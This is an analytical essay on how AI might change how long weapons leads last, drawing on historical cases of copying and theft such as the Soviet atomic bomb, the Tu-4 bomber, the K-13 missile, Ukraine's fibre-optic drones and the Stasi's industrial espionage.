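# Whether AI speeds the copying and theft of weapons as much as their invention

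## What a weapons lead is and how to calculate it

A weapons lead is the time between one state fielding a weapon and a rival fielding its equal. Britain held one in tanks during the First World War, and the United States held one in stealth aircraft at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. While a lead lasts, its holder can threaten or fight from a stronger position than it will have afterwards. The lead ends when the rival copies the weapon, steals or buys what it needs to build one, or finds a countermeasure that makes the weapon much less useful. Artificial intelligence could speed up all of these as well as the leader's work on the next weapon, so its net effect depends on which side it speeds up more.

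Russia's lead in fibre-optic drones is a simple, well-dated example. Pilots steer most of the small attack drones in the Ukraine war by radio, which the enemy can jam. A fibre-optic drone unspools a thin cable as it flies, and the pilot steers through the cable instead. Russia deployed the first model at scale in August 2024, against the Ukrainian troops then holding part of Russia's Kursk region, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia's fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* (2025). Ukrainian forces had brought one down by September. In late February 2025 Ukraine's drone forces unveiled a domestic cable spool, and in March the commander of a leading drone regiment estimated that about one Ukrainian drone unit in ten was using the weapon effectively. That same month Ukraine withdrew from Kursk, in part because the Russian drones had wrecked its only supply route. The two sides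 became more evenly matched from mid-2025, according to Sutea's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (2026). Within months Ukraine had approved more than 80 designs of its own, and one of its units now flies a version with a range of about forty kilometres.

The lead lasted six months if it ended with the Ukrainian spool, or about a year if it ended when Ukrainian units began to fly the drones in large numbers. *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia's Battlefields*, published by the Washington research institute CEPA, dates the first Russian use to spring 2024, which would make the lead longer in either case. The definition above runs from the fielding of a weapon to the fielding of its equal, so "about a year" is the best of these answers. The dates are estimates by journalists and officers and shouldn't be treated as exact to the month.

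### The five stages of catching up

A follower passes through five stages: learning that the weapon exists and works, getting information about it, understanding that information, building the weapon, and fielding it with trained forces.

In *Double or Nothing?*, a paper on how military technology spreads, Montgomery (2020) distinguishes invention, the creation of something new, from innovation, which requires putting the invention to use. Similarly, innovation here means developing and fielding a weapon that no rival yet has. Imitation means fielding, by any route, an equivalent of a weapon that a rival has already shown to work. Diffusion is the spread of a weapon or technology from its first holder to other states.

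A follower can learn that a weapon works with almost no effort, because the leader reveals this by using it. Montgomery argues that for some inventions the most valuable information is that they are possible. The biggest early secret of the atomic bomb was that it would go off. After the F-117 stealth aircraft appeared over Iraq, Russia and China invested heavily in stealth and in sensors to defeat it. But a follower can watch a weapon work and still misjudge it. According to CEPA, Kyiv at first saw no need for fibre-optic drones, and months passed before that changed.

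Montgomery lists four ways a state can get information: buy it on the open market, beg another government for help, steal it by spying, or copy what the leader has shown in public. Espionage is obtaining secret designs or data through spies, insiders or computer intrusion. Reverse engineering is working out how a captured, bought or stolen item functions and how it could be made. States combine these methods. Ukraine, for example, had a downed Russian drone to examine and could also order ready-made spools from a Chinese shopping site. Much of the useful material is not secret. *The Role of Foreign Technology Transfers in China's Defense Research* (Cheung 2014) cites one study which found that open publications can meet 80 percent or more of the demand for scientific and technical information.

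Understanding is harder to date because it happens inside people's heads. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by practice and that no blueprint or manual contains, such as how a good weld looks, which tolerance matters, and what to do when batches keep failing. The Soviet atomic bomb is the standard case. Some historians hold that spying was crucial to it, but Montgomery sides with detailed studies that give spying a minor role. The heads of the Soviet project kept the American plans from their designers and used them mainly to check the designers' work. The project also had to verify everything the spies delivered, since any of it might have been false. This took time, but it may also have helped, because Soviet physicists who had to work things out for themselves acquired tacit knowledge that a stolen drawing would not have given them.

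Building a weapon takes materials, machine tools and factories, which even a perfect design can't replace. According to Montgomery, the need for uranium held up the Soviet bomb more than the physics did. Ukraine already mass-produced ordinary drones, so its bottleneck was a steady supply of good cable, most of which came from China. Cheung identified precision manufacturing as the bottleneck in the Chinese arms industry a decade ago.

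Fielding a weapon means having enough of it, crews who know how to use it, and a force that has changed its habits to suit. In spring 2025, after the hardware had arrived, a Ukrainian drone commander told the Kyiv Independent, "We haven't completely figured out fiber optic yet." His team was still testing products from several makers, and crews had to move more often because spent cable glints in sunlight and can lead the enemy back to the launch site. In his theory of diffusion, as summarised in Strategic Studies Quarterly, the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that how far and fast an innovation spreads depends largely on the money and organisational change it demands. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, made the same point about AI in an interview for *AI and International Security* (2026), an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues. He compared a military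 that cannot assimilate the technology to a guest at a feast with a wired jaw.

To get through the later stages, a state needs absorptive capacity, which is the skills, industry and organisation required to use outside knowledge. Chinese planners divide this process into four steps, "introduce, digest, absorb, re-innovate", and Cheung matches them to the phases of a weapons programme, from the period before a concept exists to production and deployment. The four steps roughly correspond to the last four stages here. In the final step, the state produces a domestic variant, often with changes. A follower that gets that far may end up ahead on some measures, as Ukraine has on range.

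The stages overlap. For example, Ukrainian crews were flying with Chinese spools while Ukrainian factories were still learning to make them. An analyst should therefore measure a lead as the time between the two fielding dates, because adding up separate estimates for each stage usually overstates it.

### The arithmetic

Two numbers are enough for a first calculation. Let M be the years a follower takes to get through all five stages, counting from the day the leader fields the weapon. Let G be the years between one generation of the leader's weapon and the next. Then:

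- lead in years = M
- generations behind = M / G

Now suppose AI speeds innovation by a factor a and copying by a factor b. The leader brings out a new generation every G/a years, and the follower needs M/b years to copy one. Dividing the second by the first gives:

- lead in years = M / b
- generations behind = (M / G) × (a / b)

The lead in years on any one weapon depends only on how fast the rival copies it, not on the innovation factor a. How fast the leader invents affects only the lead counted in generations.

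In a hypothetical case where M = 10 and G = 15, the follower is 10/15, or 0.67, generations behind. The leader has the newest weapon to itself for ten years out of every fifteen, and the two sides are level for the other five.

Suppose next that AI makes 40% of each path ten times faster and leaves the other 60% unchanged. The 40% shrinks to 4% of the original time, so the whole path takes 64% as long, which is a speed-up of 1/0.64, or 1.56, for both sides. The table adds two cases in which one side reaches a speed-up of 3 instead.

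| Case | a | b | Lead in years | Years between the leader's generations | Generations behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 1 | 10 | 15 | 0.67 |
| Equal speed-up | 1.56 | 1.56 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 0.67 |
| Innovation gains more | 3 | 1.56 | 6.4 | 5 | 1.28 |
| Copying gains more | 1.56 | 3 | 3.3 | 9.6 | 0.35 |

With an equal speed-up, the lead falls from 10 years to 6.4, but the follower is still the same number of generations behind, and the leader still has the newest weapon to itself two-thirds of the time. An analyst who hears that "leads are shrinking" should therefore ask whether the speaker means years or generations. Years matter to a government wondering how long it has to exploit its current advantage, while generations matter more to a general wondering who will have the better equipment on some unknown future date.

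When innovation gains more, the lead is again 6.4 years, but the follower is much worse off. It finishes its copy 1.4 years after the leader has moved on to the successor, so it never catches up, and for part of every cycle it is two generations behind. Montgomery describes this outcome, noting that a rival can copy quickly and still hold an obsolete version. When copying gains more, the leader has the newest weapon to itself for only 3.3 years in every 9.6.

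The example also shows that making part of the work ten times faster shortens the total by much less. Four of the original ten years of copying shrank to less than five months, but the other six did not change. If AI had made those four years of work instantaneous, the total would still be six years, a speed-up of 1.67. To reach a factor of 3, AI would have to make about 74% of the path ten times faster. The work AI can't speed up limits the total gain, so the share it can speed up matters more than how fast it does that share.

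The untouched share is probably large for big weapons. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, puts the average time for a major American programme to deliver a capability at over 12 years. Raising a single technology one step on the Pentagon's maturity scale can take several years, and the later steps are harder. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, show how uneven AI's effect could be. They estimate that an AI system could produce and test a thousand candidate algorithms for factoring large numbers, a route to breaking codes, in minutes and for a few hundred dollars, while a team of mathematicians might cost a million dollars for one attempt that is unlikely to succeed. Yet even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. They argue that defence planning has relied on science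 and weapons programmes advancing at matching speeds, and that AI will end this. Even AI research, where almost all of the work is digital, could be slowed by shortages of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026).

M and G differ enormously between weapons. The war in Ukraine has cut development cycles from years to months, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), while a submarine class stays in service for decades. Both numbers therefore have to come from the same kind of weapon. GAO's 12 years can't simply be used for G, because a state can start work on the next generation before it finishes the current one, and the gap between generations may then be shorter than the time each takes to develop. M may also change over time. *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018) argues that the growing complexity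 of weapons has made copying harder, which would raise M. There is little evidence on a and b, and the values in the table only show how the formula behaves.

One weakness of the formula is that it treats copying time as fixed, whatever the leader does next. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) drops that assumption in an economic model of two rival AI programmes, and distinguishes several quantities that "lead" can refer to. The capability gap is the distance between the two programmes. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped. In Gan's main scenario, the calendar lag is six months and the catch-up time is twelve.

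The calendar lag and the catch-up time differ because the follower has two sources of progress, its own research and knowledge that leaks from the leader. The leak is proportional to the gap, so it shrinks as the follower catches up, eventually leaving only the follower's own slower research. If u is the ratio of leaked progress to own progress at the moment the leader stops, and the follower was keeping pace until then, the catch-up time is (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u times the calendar lag. With u = 3.9, the multiplier is 2, so a six-month lag takes twelve months to close. Gan took both durations from a published scenario and calculated the size of the leak from them, so the result that about four-fifths of the follower's progress is leaked follows from assumptions and is not a measurement. Whatever the exact numbers, a follower that mostly copies gains quickly on a distant leader and slowly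 on a near one, and it must innovate to overtake.

### Common errors

People often miscalculate a weapons lead by counting a prototype as a fielded force. British tanks first attacked on 15 September 1916, and Germany set up a tank department the same month. The first German tank, the A7V, reached the battlefield in early 1918. Measured from first use to first use, the British lead was about a year and a half. But the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online records that Germany completed only 20 A7Vs, against more than 6,000 Allied tanks of various models. Germany judged the A7V too poor a machine to justify scarce labour and materials, and relied on captured British tanks instead. Measured by fielded forces, the Allies still had a lead when the war ended. The same distinction applies to the start of a lead. Britain sent 49 tanks to France for the first attack, and only 31 got across the German lines.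 Fourteen months later, at Cambrai, it used over 400.

It is easy to make the same mistake with modern programmes. The Pentagon has a fast track for prototypes that is supposed to take no more than five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that joined it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology, and that programmes were finishing it with nothing ready to field. A rival's test flight is likewise weak evidence that it has a weapon ready to field.

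Another error is to count stolen files as a capability. Montgomery cites an estimate that China has taken about 50 terabytes of data from the United States, but that figure measures only the amount of information taken. Lindsay and Cheung argue in *From Exploitation to Innovation* (2015) that espionage does not produce innovation by itself, because a whole network of government offices and firms has to process the data, and inefficiency at any point reduces its value. Even physical parts can be worth little. Libya bought centrifuge equipment for enriching uranium from a Pakistani network but, according to Montgomery, did little more than unpack some of it. In the illustration above, if getting information takes two of the ten years, a perfect theft on the first day would cut the lead to eight.

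Countermeasures are easy to overlook, but they can end a lead without any copying. Germany used poison gas on the Western Front in April 1915 with some early success. The National Army Museum in London notes that the Allies then developed countermeasures and also began to use gas themselves. The countermeasures would have blunted the German advantage even if the Allies had never made gas shells. The U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* describes the same pattern in drone warfare, where each new capability brings a short advantage until the other side finds a counter. Both sides had looked to AI targeting to overcome jamming, but it was often less reliable than a capable pilot and needed more expensive hardware on each drone, so Russian engineers tried controlling drones through fibre-optic cable. The counters to these drones so far include nets over roads, shotguns, radar and acoustic sensors,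 but Sutea judges that none of them is a full solution.

If a countermeasure to the weapon would take C years to find and field without AI, and AI speeds that work by a factor c, the lead's useful life is M/b or C/c, whichever is shorter. Suppose copying takes 6.4 years, and AI cuts the time to a countermeasure from nine years to three. The advantage then ends after three years. A countermeasure that works only half the time removes only part of the advantage, so C should be the time needed to field one good enough to change what the leader can do.

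In a larger-scale example, Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster, so that a century's worth arrives in a decade. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. Those submarines deter because they are hard to find. If sensing advanced that fast, they could lose that protection early in their service lives, even if no rival had built a submarine to match them.

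## How long copying took before AI

An estimate of M, the years a follower needs to copy a weapon, has to start from past cases. In the four cases below, the follower had either stolen plans or a working example of the weapon, so these cases show how long copying took under fairly good conditions.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. Soviet spies had been reporting on the Western work since 1941. In October 1941, Moscow received a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible and would need only about 25 pounds of enriched uranium. According to David Holloway, a leading historian of the Soviet project, Moscow at first did nothing with the report (*David Holloway's Interview*, Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018). The German army was approaching the city, and the secret police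 chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap. Igor Kurchatov, who became the project's scientific head, first saw the material about a year later.

The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British bomb team who moved to Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, in 1944. He supplied data on plutonium, which Soviet scientists had no sample of, and a detailed description of the bomb later used on Nagasaki. The description included a sketch with the main dimensions (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). The Soviet chief designer, Yulii Khariton, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov decided to copy the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly.

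This seems to conflict with Montgomery's view that spying played a minor role. But both can be true if the design wasn't what took the time, and most of the evidence suggests it wasn't. In August 1945 the Soviet government didn't know where it would get its uranium. Gordin reports in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that an American-run trust controlled 97 percent of the world's known supply. By 1951 the Soviet project employed over 600,000 people, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium. Trouble with plutonium production also forced engineers to shut down a reactor for a year. The bomb came two years after Kurchatov's original target of 1947.

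Most estimates of the time the spies saved range from six months to two years. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites that range for Fuchs alone. In 1950 the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission put Fuchs's contribution at one to two years, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years for all the spies together. Carnegie Corporation of New York reports a vaguer estimate from Holloway, of months or even years. None of these estimates can be checked, because they concern a history that didn't happen. If they are roughly right, the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb by about 1951 without spies. Captured material also saved time. A Soviet team searching Germany in 1945 found a hundred tons of uranium oxide in Neustadt, which Kurchatov thought saved a year on the first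 experimental reactor.

Even with the stolen design, the Soviet Union copied the bomb no faster than the United States had invented it. Gordin puts the length of the American project at three and a half years. The Soviet crash programme took four years from Stalin's order of August 1945, and almost seven years passed between his first approval of research in September 1942 and the first Soviet test. Gordin also notes that no later nuclear state has built a bomb faster than the United States did, although they all knew from the start that one would work.

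Fielding the bomb took longer still. Soviet airmen first dropped an atomic bomb from an aircraft in October 1951, more than six years after Hiroshima, using a Tu-4, which was itself a copy.

### The B-29 and the Sidewinder

In 1944 three American B-29s, the most advanced bombers of the war, made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews and kept the aircraft. In 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy them as closely as he could. Tupolev's engineers took one apart, flew another and kept the third for reference. Their copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947 and entered service in 1949. The B-29 had flown its first combat mission in June 1944, so the American lead was about five years.

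Soviet engineers copying the American B-29 bomber had a complete aircraft to examine, so they could see what each part looked like, but often not how to make it. American aluminium sheet came in fractions of an inch, while Soviet mills rolled metric thicknesses. Rounding up made the bomber heavier and rounding down made it weaker, so the engineers had to recalculate the structure and choose a thickness for each part. Hundreds of factories and institutes had to learn to produce materials, instruments and electronics that were new to Soviet industry. For the engines, Tupolev used a Soviet design whose makers had started out building American engines under licence. Factories eventually built more than 800 of the copies, called Tu-4s, but by 1949 the United States already had a much larger bomber, the B-36, in service and was testing a jet bomber, the B-47.

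The Sidewinder was easier to copy. This small American missile, which steers towards the heat of an aircraft's engine, entered service in 1956. In September 1958 Taiwanese pilots fired Sidewinders at Chinese fighters over the Taiwan Strait. According to the usual account, one missile lodged in a Chinese MiG-17 without exploding, and the pilot flew it home. China gave Moscow a Sidewinder, though the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained in his memoirs that the Chinese had stalled. The Soviet copy, the K-13, was in service by about 1961.

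The lead was therefore around five years, but for about half of that time Soviet engineers had no Sidewinder to examine. Once they had one, they needed only two or three years to copy it. The missile had few moving parts and simple electronics, so engineers could learn much more of what they needed from a captured example than they could from a captured bomber. The next important American version didn't appear until the mid-1960s, which gave the Soviet Union a few years of rough equality that it never had with the Tu-4.

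### An American copy of an Iranian drone

The United States was the leader in all of the cases so far, but it has also copied other countries' weapons. The Shahed-136 is a small, propeller-driven Iranian attack drone that flies a long pre-set route and explodes on its target. Iran had it by 2021, and Russia began launching it at Ukraine in September 2022. American forces obtained one, and SpektreWorks, a small company in Arizona, developed a similar drone, the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS). The Pentagon displayed LUCAS in July 2025 and announced in December that a squadron was in the Middle East. Each drone costs about $35,000.

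LUCAS, the American copy, came about four years after Iran fielded the Shahed drone and three years after Russia first used it in Ukraine. Nothing in a Shahed is difficult for the American aerospace industry to make, so most of the delay probably came before anyone placed an order. For decades the Pentagon had preferred small numbers of precise, expensive missiles, and only the war in Ukraine showed how much cheap, slow drones could do in large numbers. LUCAS is also a less clean baseline for copying without AI than the three Soviet copies, because it appeared after engineers had begun to use capable AI models.

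| Copy | Leader's weapon fielded | Copy fielded | Lead | Shortcut | Longest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | 1945 | Tested 1949, dropped from an aircraft 1951 | 4 to 6 years | Plans from spies, above all Fuchs | Building: uranium and plutonium |
| Tu-4 bomber | 1944 | 1949 | 5 years | Three interned B-29s | Building: materials, instruments, electronics |
| K-13 missile | 1956 | About 1961 | 5 years | A Sidewinder that failed to explode | Getting an example, then building; roughly equal |
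| LUCAS drone | 2021 | 2025 | 4 years | A captured Shahed-136 | Deciding to build one |

The leads in the table are similar, given how different the weapons are. The time from getting the shortcut to fielding the copy varies more: at least four years for the bomb and the Tu-4, two or three for the K-13, and probably less than three for LUCAS. An analyst who knows that a rival already has an example of a weapon should use these shorter figures.

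### What the Stasi's thefts were worth

A few famous cases can't show what stolen information is worth on average. The best attempt to measure it uses the files of the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security. The Stasi stole Western technology on a huge scale and logged each item in a database. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson 2020) compares this flow of information with the productivity gap between West and East German industry from 1970 to 1989. A working paper with the same title (Glitz and Meyersson 2017) describes the data and method in detail.

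The database holds 189,725 items from 2,968 informants. Stasi evaluators had labelled each item with keywords, which Glitz and Meyersson used to assign the items to 16 industrial sectors. For each sector they calculated total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital. They tested whether sectors that received more stolen information, relative to their size, narrowed the productivity gap with their West German counterparts more over the next three years. They allowed for the initial gap, patenting in both countries, lasting differences between sectors, and differences between years.

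The Stasi may have aimed its spies at the sectors that were falling behind, which would hide some of the benefit. To account for this, Glitz and Meyersson made one estimate using only the flow of information expected from informants already in place in 1970, and another using what happened when productive informants stopped reporting. Both gave somewhat larger effects than the main estimate. Glitz and Meyersson also found, as expected, that the thefts did not predict how 18 other developed countries gained on West Germany.

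The published estimate is that, without espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. The working paper's estimate was equivalent to about 6 percent. If productivity grows at 2 percent a year, two decades of unusually successful spying may have been worth roughly three to seven years of ordinary progress. West German industry was still almost three times as productive as East German industry at the end of that period.

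Most of the benefit also came from the few items that the Stasi had rated "very valuable", under 3 percent of those it assessed, although items with low ratings also appeared to help. Stolen information helped most in sectors that were already close to West Germany's level. The estimated effect in the closest quarter of sectors was about six times that in the third-closest quarter, and in the most backward quarter Glitz and Meyersson could not distinguish it from zero. One would expect this if absorptive capacity limits what a thief can use.

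East Germany's computing and electronics sector received far more stolen material than any other, but still fell further behind West Germany's. West German productivity in the sector was 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. The working paper estimates that it would have been 6.6 times without the thefts. In one case from the sector, the head of the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena applied to the Stasi in November 1986 for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered the main items 18 to 22 months later, between May and September 1988, and only then could the engineers begin to work out how to manufacture the chip.

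Judging by patents, theft displaced domestic research. Sectors that received more stolen information later filed fewer patent applications. In the working paper's simulation, East Germany without spies would have made up roughly a quarter of the resulting loss by doing more research of its own. Patents are an imperfect measure, because a firm that builds on a stolen design may have nothing to patent even if its engineers work as much as before. Still, OODA Loop quotes Meyersson as calling espionage "a way to keep up" and not a strategy for becoming a world leader.

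The study's main limitation for weapons analysts is that it covers civilian industry. Its 16 sectors exclude the military and aerospace, although "military technology" was among the most common keywords in the database. East Germany was also under a trade embargo, which cut it off from many legal ways to get the same knowledge and may have made theft more valuable to it than to a state that can buy freely.

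### Imitation compared with innovation

In 1981, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner compared the cost and time of imitating a product with those of creating it. Mansfield summarises the results in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. The team collected data from American firms on 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Rivals had already imitated 34 of them. For the other 14, the innovating firm estimated the cost and time of imitation.

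On average, imitation cost 65 percent as much as innovation and took 70 percent as long. Both times ran from the start of applied research to the day the product went on sale. But products varied widely. For about half of them, imitation took either less than 40 percent as long as innovation or longer than innovation had. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation, often because rivals lacked the know-how that the innovator had gained from long experience with similar products.

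The weapons above fit within this spread. The Soviet bomb took four years of full effort and the American one three and a half, a ratio of about 1.1. The B-29 took a little over four years from the US Army's request for designs to its first combat, and the Tu-4 took about four from Stalin's order to service, a ratio of roughly 0.9. The Sidewinder took the US Navy at least six years and the Soviet copy took two or three, a ratio below a half. These ratios are crude, partly because the Soviet Union was rebuilding after the Second World War when it copied the bomb and the bomber. But they suggest that having an example saves much more time on a simple device than on a complicated one.

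Mansfield's average ratio of 0.7 also gives a first guess at M when no comparable case exists. If a leader took ten years to develop a weapon, and a rival starts work on the day the leader fields it, that ratio implies a lead of seven years. About half of Mansfield's products had ratios below 0.4 or above 1, which would imply a lead of less than four years or more than ten. Any delay before the rival starts has to be added, since Mansfield's measure doesn't include it, and this delay can be most of the total, as it was for LUCAS. If the rival started before the leader fielded the weapon, as the Soviet physicists did, the lead is shorter than the ratio implies.

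The firms Mansfield studied were copying legally. Stolen manufacturing data could reduce the ratio of copying time to invention time, but weapons makers try much harder than ordinary companies to keep such data secret. Weapons are also harder to obtain than commercial products, which an imitator can usually buy in a shop.

### How a baseline can mislead

The most serious problem is that people remember the copies that worked. Lewis (2014), in *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, told a US congressional commission that many countries had tried to build advanced arms and failed, and that among developing countries only China showed signs of succeeding. Few of those failures have a well-known name or a date of entry into service, so they rarely appear in a table like the one above. Suppose that five states try to copy a weapon, two succeed after five years, and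 the other three still have nothing after twenty. The average among the successes is five years, but the median for all five states is more than twenty. Mansfield's sample suffers less from this problem because it includes products that no one had yet imitated, though for those it relies on the innovators' guesses.

Successful followers have often been close behind the leader before they started copying. By 1941 Khariton and another Soviet physicist, Yakov Zeldovich, had independently calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of fissile material. Holloway thinks the Soviet Union had people who could use the intelligence and would have built a bomb without it, only more slowly. The Stasi results suggest that such expertise matters generally. The four years the Soviet Union took to build its bomb are therefore a poor guide to how long a state without strong physicists would need,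 even with the same plans.

Copying time also depends on how much a state is willing to sacrifice, which outsiders judge badly. In the autumn of 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, gave estimates of five to twenty years for a Soviet bomb. Gordin points out that Groves was right about the obstacles of uranium, ruined industry and the needs of civilians. Groves didn't foresee that Stalin would override all of them. In September 1948 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date. Houghton writes that the Soviet bomb took half the time American intelligence had predicted. In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) argue that the expectation of a long monopoly helps to explain why Washington didn't attack first.

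Gordin found that most of those forecasters also failed to say whether they meant a working reactor, a first test, a stockpile or a bomb that could reach America. "Five years" was a popular answer in 1945, and people were still giving it in 1948, when it meant 1953. A baseline is only useful if it measures the same thing as the forecast, so an analyst who wants the date of a fielded Soviet bomb should start from six years, not four.

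An average copying time across all weapons would describe none of them well. A cheap drone and a nuclear weapon differ in the number of parts, the materials and the skills they need, so it is better to use a separate range for each kind of weapon.

### Ranges for simple, intermediate and complex weapons

These ranges assume a capable follower that succeeds. They rest on very few cases and should be treated as starting points.

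Countries have taken one to four years to copy simple weapons, which they can build mostly from parts their industry already makes. Ukraine took about a year to match Russia's fibre-optic drones while fighting for survival. The United States took about four years to field its version of the Shahed. The low end is the better estimate when the copying country is at war and clearly wants the weapon, and the high end when its armed forces have yet to be convinced of the weapon's value.

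Two to five years is a reasonable estimate for copying an intermediate weapon, such as a guided missile with one or two difficult components. This range depends heavily on a single case, the K-13. Copying takes about two years if the copying country gets an example of the weapon almost at once, and about five if it has to wait for one, as the Soviet Union did.

A great power that treats the copy as a national emergency needs about four to six years to copy a complex weapon, meaning one that requires new materials and whole new branches of industry. The Soviet atomic bomb and the Tu-4 both fall within that range. Without that priority, or with a more complicated weapon, ten years or more is a better guess. China's first stealth fighter, for example, entered service about twelve years after the American F-22. With complex weapons like these, there is also a substantial chance that the follower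 never fields an equal.

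## Why complex weapons resist copying

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, two researchers on military technology, give the best-known explanation of why complex weapons take so long to copy. They argue that weapons have become so complex since the late nineteenth century that a stolen design now saves much less work than it once did. Many scholars of international relations had instead assumed that a latecomer could cheaply copy what the leader had paid to discover, and that global trade and computer intrusion were making this easier.

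### The argument step by step

The argument's first premise is that a weapon with more parts can go wrong in more ways. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Five hundred parts can form about 125,000 pairs, and 300,000 can form 45 billion. Most of those pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Software has also grown, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 Phantom of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22 and 5.6 million in the F-35.

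Very small faults can ruin an aircraft. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch will spoil a stealth aircraft's low visibility to radar. A difference of a tenth of a millimetre can matter in an engine. In an interview with Gady of The Diplomat, Mauro Gilli also cited impurities in cast turbine blades and slight changes in the chemistry of a rubber seal. Even a perfect part can corrode because of the metal next to it.

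A rough calculation shows why this puts a follower at a disadvantage. Suppose each part has one chance in 100,000 of a serious fault, faults are independent, and a single fault ruins the aircraft. An aircraft with 500 parts then has a 99.5 percent chance of having no serious fault, but one with 300,000 parts has only a 5 percent chance. If the maker cuts the fault rate to one in a million, the larger aircraft's chance rises to 74 percent. Real aircraft have backups and inspections, so these numbers only illustrate the effect. But factories good enough for an old weapon can fall far short of what a new one requires. The same problem affects software. Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, describe 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of code as a relatively small error rate. At that rate, the F-22's software would contain about 10,000 defects.

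Engineers rely heavily on tacit knowledge to remove faults from complex weapons. They pick it up by building prototypes, testing them and watching them fail. Someone with thirty years in manufacturing can often tell, without being able to explain why, which of two designs will be easier to make. Most of this knowledge is not written down, and the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-writers argue that knowledge that cannot be written down is very hard to steal.

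The United States once struggled to reproduce a material used in its own nuclear warheads. It needed more of the material, called Fogbank, to refurbish them, but few records of the 1980s production process survived and nearly all the experts had retired or left. Making Fogbank again took ten years and more than $90 million.

This knowledge also belongs to organisations more than to individuals. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first stealth aircraft to enter service, while more than 6,000 have worked on the F-35. A defector from a project of that size can bring only a fraction of what a rival needs. A country can also no longer simply switch its civilian factories to making weapons, as it could a century ago. During the First World War, the carmaker Rolls-Royce was delivering excellent aircraft engines within a year of starting. Today, military engine makers use machine tools more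 precise than any commercial company needs. During the Cold War, spies gave the Soviet Union information on making the quiet propellers of American submarines, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to produce them.

Stolen designs still have some value. Mauro Gilli told Gady that it is much better to have foreign designs than not to have them. But stolen files may be outdated or incomplete, contain instructions the thief can't understand, or leave out how to fit the parts together.

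### Battleships and stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli test the argument on two rising powers, each trying to match the most advanced weapon of its day.

| | Germany and the Dreadnought | China and the F-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's weapon in service | 1906 | 2005 |
| Time to a copy | 3 to 5 years | 12 years |
| Access to foreign designs | Limited, and often unused | Massive, through theft, purchase and licences |
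| Quality of the copy | Equal, and better in some respects | Inferior as of 2018 |

HMS Dreadnought carried only big guns and made every earlier battleship obsolete. Germany caught up despite a weak start. It had bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876, and Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the naval build-up, opposed larger ships because of their cost. The navy had known of the all-big-gun idea since 1903, but its yards kept working on obsolete designs until late 1905. Even so, German turbines were as good as Britain's by about 1910, and six inches of armour from the steelmaker Krupp protected a ship about as well as eight inches of British plate. When the two fleets fought at Jutland in 1916, the British hit with 2.45 percent of their shells and the Germans with 2.3 percent.

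China had more help. Its hackers took designs of American stealth fighters, and it obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999. Russia licensed China to build the Su-27 fighter and sent experts to train Chinese workers. Yet the J-20, China's rival to the F-22, entered service in 2017 with weaker engines, faulty flight software and features that made it easier to detect from the side and rear.

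Copying also saved China little time. The F-22 took about twenty years from the start of the project to operational service, and the J-20 took roughly as long. The ratio of copying time to original development time was therefore about 1, compared with Mansfield's average of 0.7 for civilian products. How much money China saved is less clear. Gilli and Gilli put the saving at 14 to 20 percent per aircraft, but the estimates they cite, $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply 16 to 30 percent.

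The evidence is stronger for engines than for the aircraft as a whole, because an engine's reliability is easier to measure than an aircraft's stealth. At one point the engines in China's version of the Su-27 reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flight hours, compared with every 400 hours for those in the Russian original. China spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015. The WS-15, the engine meant for the J-20, exploded in a ground test in 2015, and three years later engineers had still not found the main cause.

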